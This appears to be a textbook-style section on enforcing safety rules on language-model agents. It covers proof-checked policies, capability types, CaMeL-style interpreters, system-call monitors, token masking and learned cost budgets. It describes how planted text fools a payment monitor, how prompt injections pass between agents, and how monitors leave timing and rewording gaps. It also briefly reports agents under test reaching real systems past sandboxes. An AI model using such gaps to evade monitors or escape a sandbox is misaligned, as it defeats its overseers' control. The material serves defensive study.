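An attacker can write some of the text from which a monitor takes its facts. Kekatos and colleagues added one line to each flagged run that presented the attacker's account as a known payee. The monitor then accepted 94% of the transfers it had flagged before. The mistake involved no language model, since the monitor read the planted line as account data. They fixed it by trusting a payee only if a lookup made by the agent had returned the name. The planted lines then had no effect, and the monitor flagged as many attacks and harmless runs as before.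 An attacker who can forge a lookup or take control of the tool that answers it would still get past the monitor.

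## Code and free text as actions

A tool call runs one function, and an engineer can write down what that function does. Many language-model agents also write and run whole programs, or write messages for people to read. An engineer could treat "run this program" as a single tool call with the program's text as its argument, but the abstraction would then have to describe the effect of every possible program.

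### Why no checker can decide which programs are safe

In 1953 Henry Rice proved that no program can decide, for every program it receives, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

No checker can always tell whether a program will ever delete the customer database. If one could, it could also tell whether any given program $P$ finishes. Let $Q$ be a program that runs $P$ with any delete commands disabled and then deletes the database. $Q$ deletes the database exactly when $P$ finishes, so checking $Q$ would reveal whether $P$ finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program.

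Even very short programs can be hard to check for safety. A few lines of code can search for an odd perfect number, an odd number that equals the sum of its smaller divisors, and delete the database on finding one. To decide whether this program is safe, a checker would have to determine whether such a number exists, which mathematicians have studied for centuries without finding an answer.

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but a checker can still accept only programs it can prove safe and reject all others, including some safe ones. The crudest such checker rejects everything. A better one accepts programs that contain no delete command and no command that starts another program. It would reject $Q$ even if $P$ never finishes, which sacrifices some usefulness but no safety. A coarse abstraction of a water tank likewise rejects some safe actions.

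The theorem also concerns every possible run of a program. Monitoring a single run is easier because the monitor only has to check whether the next operation breaks the rule.

### Proving a property before the program runs

In the 1990s George Necula and Peter Lee developed proof-carrying code, in which the sender of a program attaches a proof that the program obeys the receiver's rule. Finding such a proof can be hard, but checking one is mechanical, so the receiver only has to trust a small proof checker. The sender could also be a language model. If the proof is missing or wrong, the receiver doesn't run the program.

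Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, apply proof to a different program, the policy function that checks the agent's actions. Suppose the rule is that the agent may not send email outside the company. A language model writes a Python function that returns "allow" or "deny", together with conditions on its inputs and outputs. A verifier then tries to prove

$$\{C_{\text{pre}}\}\; p\; \{C_{\text{post}}\}$$

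which means that if condition $C_{\text{pre}}$ holds when the function $p$ starts, then $C_{\text{post}}$ holds when it ends. Here $C_{\text{post}}$ could be that whenever the function returns "allow", every recipient has a company address. A function that checked only the first recipient would fail, and the verifier could return a counterexample with an outside address in second place. The language model then repairs the function.

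The proof doesn't cover the function's inputs. At run time, another language model reads the agent's output and fills in the list of recipients. The prompt that Miculicich and colleagues use includes an example in which the text gives an email address for one recipient and only a name for the other. The example's answer lists addresses for both, so one of them is made up. A policy function that has been proved correct can therefore still check an address to which no email is being sent.

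VeriGuard was tested on a benchmark with four kinds of attack, including hostile text in tool outputs, and compared with a guardrail that asks a language model whether the agent's action complies with the policy. Both defences stopped every attack.

| Model | Successful attacks, no defence | Tasks completed, guardrail | Tasks completed, VeriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.9% | 40.2% | 63.3% |
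| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1% | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.7% | 44.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.9% | 68.3% | 85.1% |

VeriGuard's advantage is therefore that it lets the agent finish more of its work. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's components one at a time, the attack success rate reached 0% before they added formal verification, so little of the measured security comes from the proof. The proof still covers inputs that no test tried, but it only shows that the code meets conditions that a language model wrote, and Miculicich and colleagues say a user has to check those conditions by hand.

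The choice of response to a violation mattered more. Ending the whole task stopped every attack, but the agent completed no tasks. Explaining the violation to the agent and letting it replan completed 62.1% of tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 11.9% of attacks succeeded. Explaining the violation and also blocking the offending tool call gave the result in the table.

A compiler can check the code an agent writes. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has the agent write its programs in Scala 3, whose experimental type checker can track capabilities. A capability is a value that permits some effect, such as a handle for writing to a file. Each function's type lists the capabilities it uses, so the compiler can tell, without running the function, which effects it could have.

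To protect secrets, the system wraps them in a container. The agent can apply a function to the contents, but the result stays in the container, and the compiler accepts only functions that use no capabilities. Suppose the container holds a contract and $f$ is a file:

- A function that converts the contract to capital letters compiles.
- A function that writes the contract to $f$ doesn't compile, because its type mentions $f$.
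- A function that writes only the word "done" to $f$ doesn't compile either, although it reveals nothing about the contract.

The last case is a drawback of conservative checking. If the agent prints the container, the agent sees only a row of asterisks, while the user sees the contents on a separate channel. For tasks such as summarising a secret document, the agent can pass the container to a second, trusted model, which returns the summary in another container.

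Odersky and colleagues ran 131 trials for each of two models, most of them ordinary tasks with an attack planted in the files. Neither model leaked a secret when the secrets were in the containers, but when they were plain text, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. The types did not hinder ordinary work. On a customer-service benchmark, three models solved 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points more tasks by writing Scala than by making normal tool calls, and at most 8% of their programs needed a second attempt to compile. In *LACUNA* (2026), a model fills gaps in a larger program, and the compiler limits the new code to the capabilities available at each gap.

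### Running the program in a restricted interpreter

In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in text that an agent reads, and the model may follow them. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced a defense called CaMeL in 2025. It uses two language models and an interpreter, the program that executes the agent's code line by line. A privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and returns values, but cannot call tools.

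Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a short plan as an example:

1. Read the messages in the channel "general".
2. Have the quarantined model extract Bob's email address from them.
3. Send "Meeting at 3pm" to that address.

The privileged model writes this plan before anyone reads the messages, so an attacker who posts in the channel can't add a fourth step but can still post a false address for Bob. The interpreter therefore labels every value with its sources and permitted readers, and a value computed from others inherits their labels. Before the third step, a policy function receives the call, its arguments and their labels. If the policy forbids recipients that come from channel messages, the interpreter doesn't send the message.

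The interpreter checks each call when the plan reaches it, using the actual arguments, so Rice's theorem is not an obstacle. The restricted language leaves out constructs that are hard to track.

Schneider's proof implies that no monitor can exactly enforce a ban on leaking a secret. If values carry labels, a monitor can enforce a stricter rule, that no value labeled secret may enter an outside tool, but this rule also blocks harmless calls. For example, if Bob's address really is in the channel, the rule blocks the message the user wanted.

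The downside can be large. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares two sets of rules on AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark, with an agent based on GPT-4o. One set tracks information flow throughout, while the other checks only where certain arguments of certain actions come from. The baseline repeats the user's request after each batch of tool outputs.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack |
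|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the request | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Information-flow rules | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| Rules about specific arguments | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The narrower rules stopped nearly as many attacks and let the agent complete almost twice as many tasks.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows that CaMeL's labels miss some information flows, because a program can reveal a secret by skipping a step and because ordinary code around the interpreter has no labels. It introduces a small language in which every value carries a label, and proves noninterference for all its programs, including those that generate and run code. Noninterference roughly means that secret inputs can't influence public results, except through whether the program finishes. A proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified the theorem for the interpreter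 that actually calls the model.

On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent resisted the attack in all but 2 of 1,296 runs. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with CaMeL's policies switched off. Switching those policies on halved CaMeL's score.

CaMeL's policies apply to one call at a time, so they can't easily express a rule such as "close every incident ticket before you finish". Nikolaou and colleagues check such rules on the plan itself, before any tool runs. Their program turns the plan into a finite-state model with a state for each point in the code, and records which tools have run and where each value came from. A model checker then tests the rules on every path. If a path breaks a rule, the program describes that path to the privileged model, which revises the plan. Rejecting a bad plan at this stage avoids the work of running it and leaves no actions to undo.

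This model can also be too coarse an abstraction because it replaces each loop with a free choice between running another round and leaving. For example, a plan might use a loop to ask two managers for approval before disconnecting a computer from the network. The real loop always runs twice, but if the model allows it to end before the first round, the model contains a path without any approval, and the checker rejects a safe plan.

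The guarantee can also fail when several such agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which every agent ran CaMeL, yet an attack succeeded because text that one agent treated as data reached the next agent as its user's instructions. They fixed this by passing data between agents on a separate channel that preserves the data's labels. On their benchmark, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with the labelled channel. Few of the benchmark's attacks succeed against agents that run CaMeL separately, so the weakness is hardly visible in the average.

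### Checking effects at the operating system

A program in any language must make a system call to the operating system to open a file, connect to a network or start another program. There are a few hundred kinds of system call, and their arguments have types, so a monitor that intercepts these calls can check them much as a shield checks tool calls.

Suppose an agent writes a script to tidy a project folder. The script may delete files only in the subfolder "tmp", and it may not use the network after reading anything in the subfolder "secrets". The second rule is Schneider's example of no sending after reading, and the monitor needs two states for it:

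| Request | Before reading a secret | After reading a secret |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file in "secrets" | Allow, and change state | Allow |
| Delete a file in "tmp" | Allow | Allow |
| Delete any other file | Refuse | Refuse |
| Connect to the network | Allow | Refuse |
| Start another program | Allow, with the same state | Allow, with the same state |

A script may use other data to compute the name of the file it deletes, so no checker can always predict the name by reading the script. A monitor that checks the script's requests to the operating system doesn't have to predict it, because the request to delete the file identifies it.

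Refusing a request can still cause trouble, because the monitor may stop a script that has moved only 40 of 100 files. One remedy is to run the script on a copy of the folder and replace the original only if the whole run obeyed the rules. Ligatti and colleagues studied this method of holding actions back, which works for files because nobody outside needs to see the intermediate steps.

The library of Odersky and colleagues similarly limits an agent to one folder, a list of permitted commands and a list of permitted network addresses. MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% of 300 programming tasks with the library and 43.3% with ordinary tools, a difference of five tasks. The library's checks apply only within the programming language, so they don't cover outside programs that the agent starts. Odersky and colleagues therefore recommend also running the agent in a sandbox.

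A sandbox protects outside systems only if its boundary holds. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents under test had reached real systems despite restrictions.

| Check | Channels it covers | Channels it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proved policy function | The actions that engineers route through it | Effects inside a program that the agent runs |
| Compiler that tracks capabilities | Files, network and secrets, if the code reaches them through the library | Timing, and outside programs that the code starts |
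| CaMeL's interpreter | Tool calls and the data in their arguments | Timing, and text that the user reads |
| Operating system | Files, network and other programs, for code in any language | Timing, and the meaning of data sent to a permitted address |

Three of the lists include timing because a program can leak a secret through how long it takes to run. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that CaMeL trusts the user's first prompt completely, so it does not stop an attack contained in that prompt.

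### Masking tokens

A language model writes one token at a time from a finite vocabulary, so a program can mask its tokens just as a preemptive shield masks an agent's actions. The token shield of Anand and colleagues does this for tool calls. The same method can make any generated text follow a chosen format.

Suppose the model has to write a price as one or more digits, a point and two more digits. To keep the example small, let the vocabulary contain only "0", "12", ".", ".5" and a token that ends the text. An automaton keeps track of how far the price has got:

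| So far | "0" | "12" | "." | ".5" | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Whole digits | Whole digits | Error | Error | Error |
| Whole digits | Whole digits | Whole digits | Point | One decimal | Error |
| Point | One decimal | Two decimals | Error | Error | Error |
| One decimal | Two decimals | Error | Error | Error | Error |
| Two decimals | Error | Error | Error | Error | Finished |

At each step, the program removes every token that leads to an error and rescales the other probabilities. Suppose the model is writing a price and has written "12" so far. Its first choice is to end the text there, its second is ".5" and its third is ".". The price isn't complete, so the program removes the end token.

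Computing the mask requires some lookahead. If the vocabulary lacked the token "0", a price with one decimal could never be completed, so the program would have to delete that state and then forbid ".5" after the whole digits. This is the deletion procedure for a safety game with no opponent, because nothing else acts while the model writes. With five states and 50,000 tokens, the table has 250,000 entries, and the program computes it once.

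The mask also causes a mistake in the example. The model's most likely answer was 12, which is 12.00 in the required format. After the program removed the end token, the most likely continuation was ".5", which leads to 12.50, a correctly formatted but wrong price.

A finite automaton can't check formats with unlimited nesting, such as brackets within brackets, because it would need a separate state for every depth. For these formats, the program uses a grammar and keeps a stack of the brackets still open.

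Code can also satisfy a grammar and fail to compile, for example by passing a number to a function that expects text. Type-constrained generation extends the mask to such errors. Suppose the model has written "send(", the function expects text, and the variable "total" holds a number. The mask can't forbid "total", because "total.toString()" is text, so it allows "total" and then forbids the closing bracket until the model has written a conversion. At each token, the decoder therefore has to check whether the unfinished expression can still become one of the required type. For rich type systems this search can be slow or even undecidable. A designer can then check whole pieces instead and regenerate those that fail, as Kamath and colleagues do for tool calls and Odersky and colleagues do for programs.

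### Why the form of a text isn't enough

Masks can also forbid strings. An automaton can keep a model from writing "password", even if the model splits the word into several tokens, but it doesn't stop the model from describing a password or translating the word into French.

A program's code can determine what will happen when it runs. The definition of Scala specifies what a program does, and the compiler of Odersky and colleagues uses this to derive guarantees about file and network access from a program's type. No comparable definition specifies what a person will do after reading a sentence. "Take two tablets now" may help one patient and poison another who has just taken four, so no function of the text alone can label it correctly for both. Adding the conversation to the input helps, but the conversation may not mention the earlier tablets.

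A shield needs a label function that it can rely on, and for text nobody has one. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, separates the two cases with an assistant that sends email and moves money under three rules:

- The total transferred to any recipient in one day must stay below a cap.
- After the user revokes access, the assistant sends nothing more.
- No email with personal data goes to a recipient who isn't on an approved list.

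A program can check the first two rules exactly, using a counter for each recipient and a single bit for revocation. For the email rule, it can look up the recipient, but it needs a fallible classifier to judge whether the text contains personal data.

Suppose such a classifier misses 5% of the emails with personal data and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If 20 of 1,000 emails to unapproved recipients contain personal data, the shield lets about one of them through and blocks 98 harmless ones. A stricter threshold reduces misses but blocks more harmless emails. Ray shows that for a fixed stream of emails, the best possible trade-off depends only on the information available to the classifier, so no extra rule or combination of classifiers that uses the same information can improve on it.

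The stream isn't fixed if the agent can respond to refusals. It may rewrite a refused email, so error rates from recorded runs don't determine how the shield performs in use. An attacker can also reword a text to get past the classifier. Ray finds that an error-rate bound computed from ordinary examples doesn't carry over to such texts. The bound also doesn't guarantee a useful classifier, since one that blocks everything satisfies it.

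### A guarantee relative to a learned cost

Some researchers apply the mathematics of safe reinforcement learning but use a learned model to supply the safety labels. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh et al., 2025) treats a chatbot's answer as a run in an MDP. The state is the prompt and the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token. The environment is therefore known exactly, which is rare for a shield. The only uncertain part is the cost function $c$, which scores how harmful each addition to the text is. In the experiments, $c$ is a trained language model.

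The answer has a budget $d$ for its total cost. A tracker $z$ records what is left of it:

$$z_0 = d, \qquad z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma}$$

where $c_t$ is the cost of token $t$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 1$, a budget of 10 and tokens that cost 3, 4 and 2, the tracker falls to 7, then 3, then 1. Another token of cost 2 would take it below zero. The method also has a task cost, which is lower for more helpful answers, and it sets this cost to infinity whenever the tracker reaches zero or less.

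Their theorem starts from the policy with the lowest expected task cost. If that cost is finite, the policy keeps

$$\sum_t \gamma^t c_t \le d$$

with probability 1. If the policy went over the budget with any positive probability, its expected cost would be infinite. This is stronger than the usual constraint on the average cost, which a policy can meet with many harmless answers and a few terrible ones.

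Several conditions limit what the theorem says about a real chatbot:

- **The cost function has to be right.** If it gives a dangerous answer a cost of 2, the answer fits the budget and the theorem still holds.
- **An answer within the budget has to exist.** If every policy risks going over, no policy has a finite expected cost and the theorem doesn't apply.
- **The policy has to be optimal.** The working system, InferenceGuard, only approximates it. It samples several blocks of tokens, keeps the most promising, and uses a small trained network to predict whether the finished answer will stay within the budget.

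InferenceGuard only approximates the theorem's ideal policy, which would never exceed the budget, so its answers sometimes do. Ji and colleagues tested it on a standard set of safety prompts with two 7-billion-parameter models. All answers stayed within the budget with Beaver, which already had safety training, but only 91.04% did with Alpaca, which had none. For both models, InferenceGuard had the highest share of answers within the budget. ARGS, a rival method, could also give safe answers, but most were very short and scored poorly for helpfulness.

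The same kind of learned cost model both steered the system and determined which answers counted as safe, so an error in the cost model would lower neither percentage. The theorem has no condition about who writes the prompt, but a prompt designed to mislead the model could also mislead the cost function. Ji and colleagues leave such attacks to later work.
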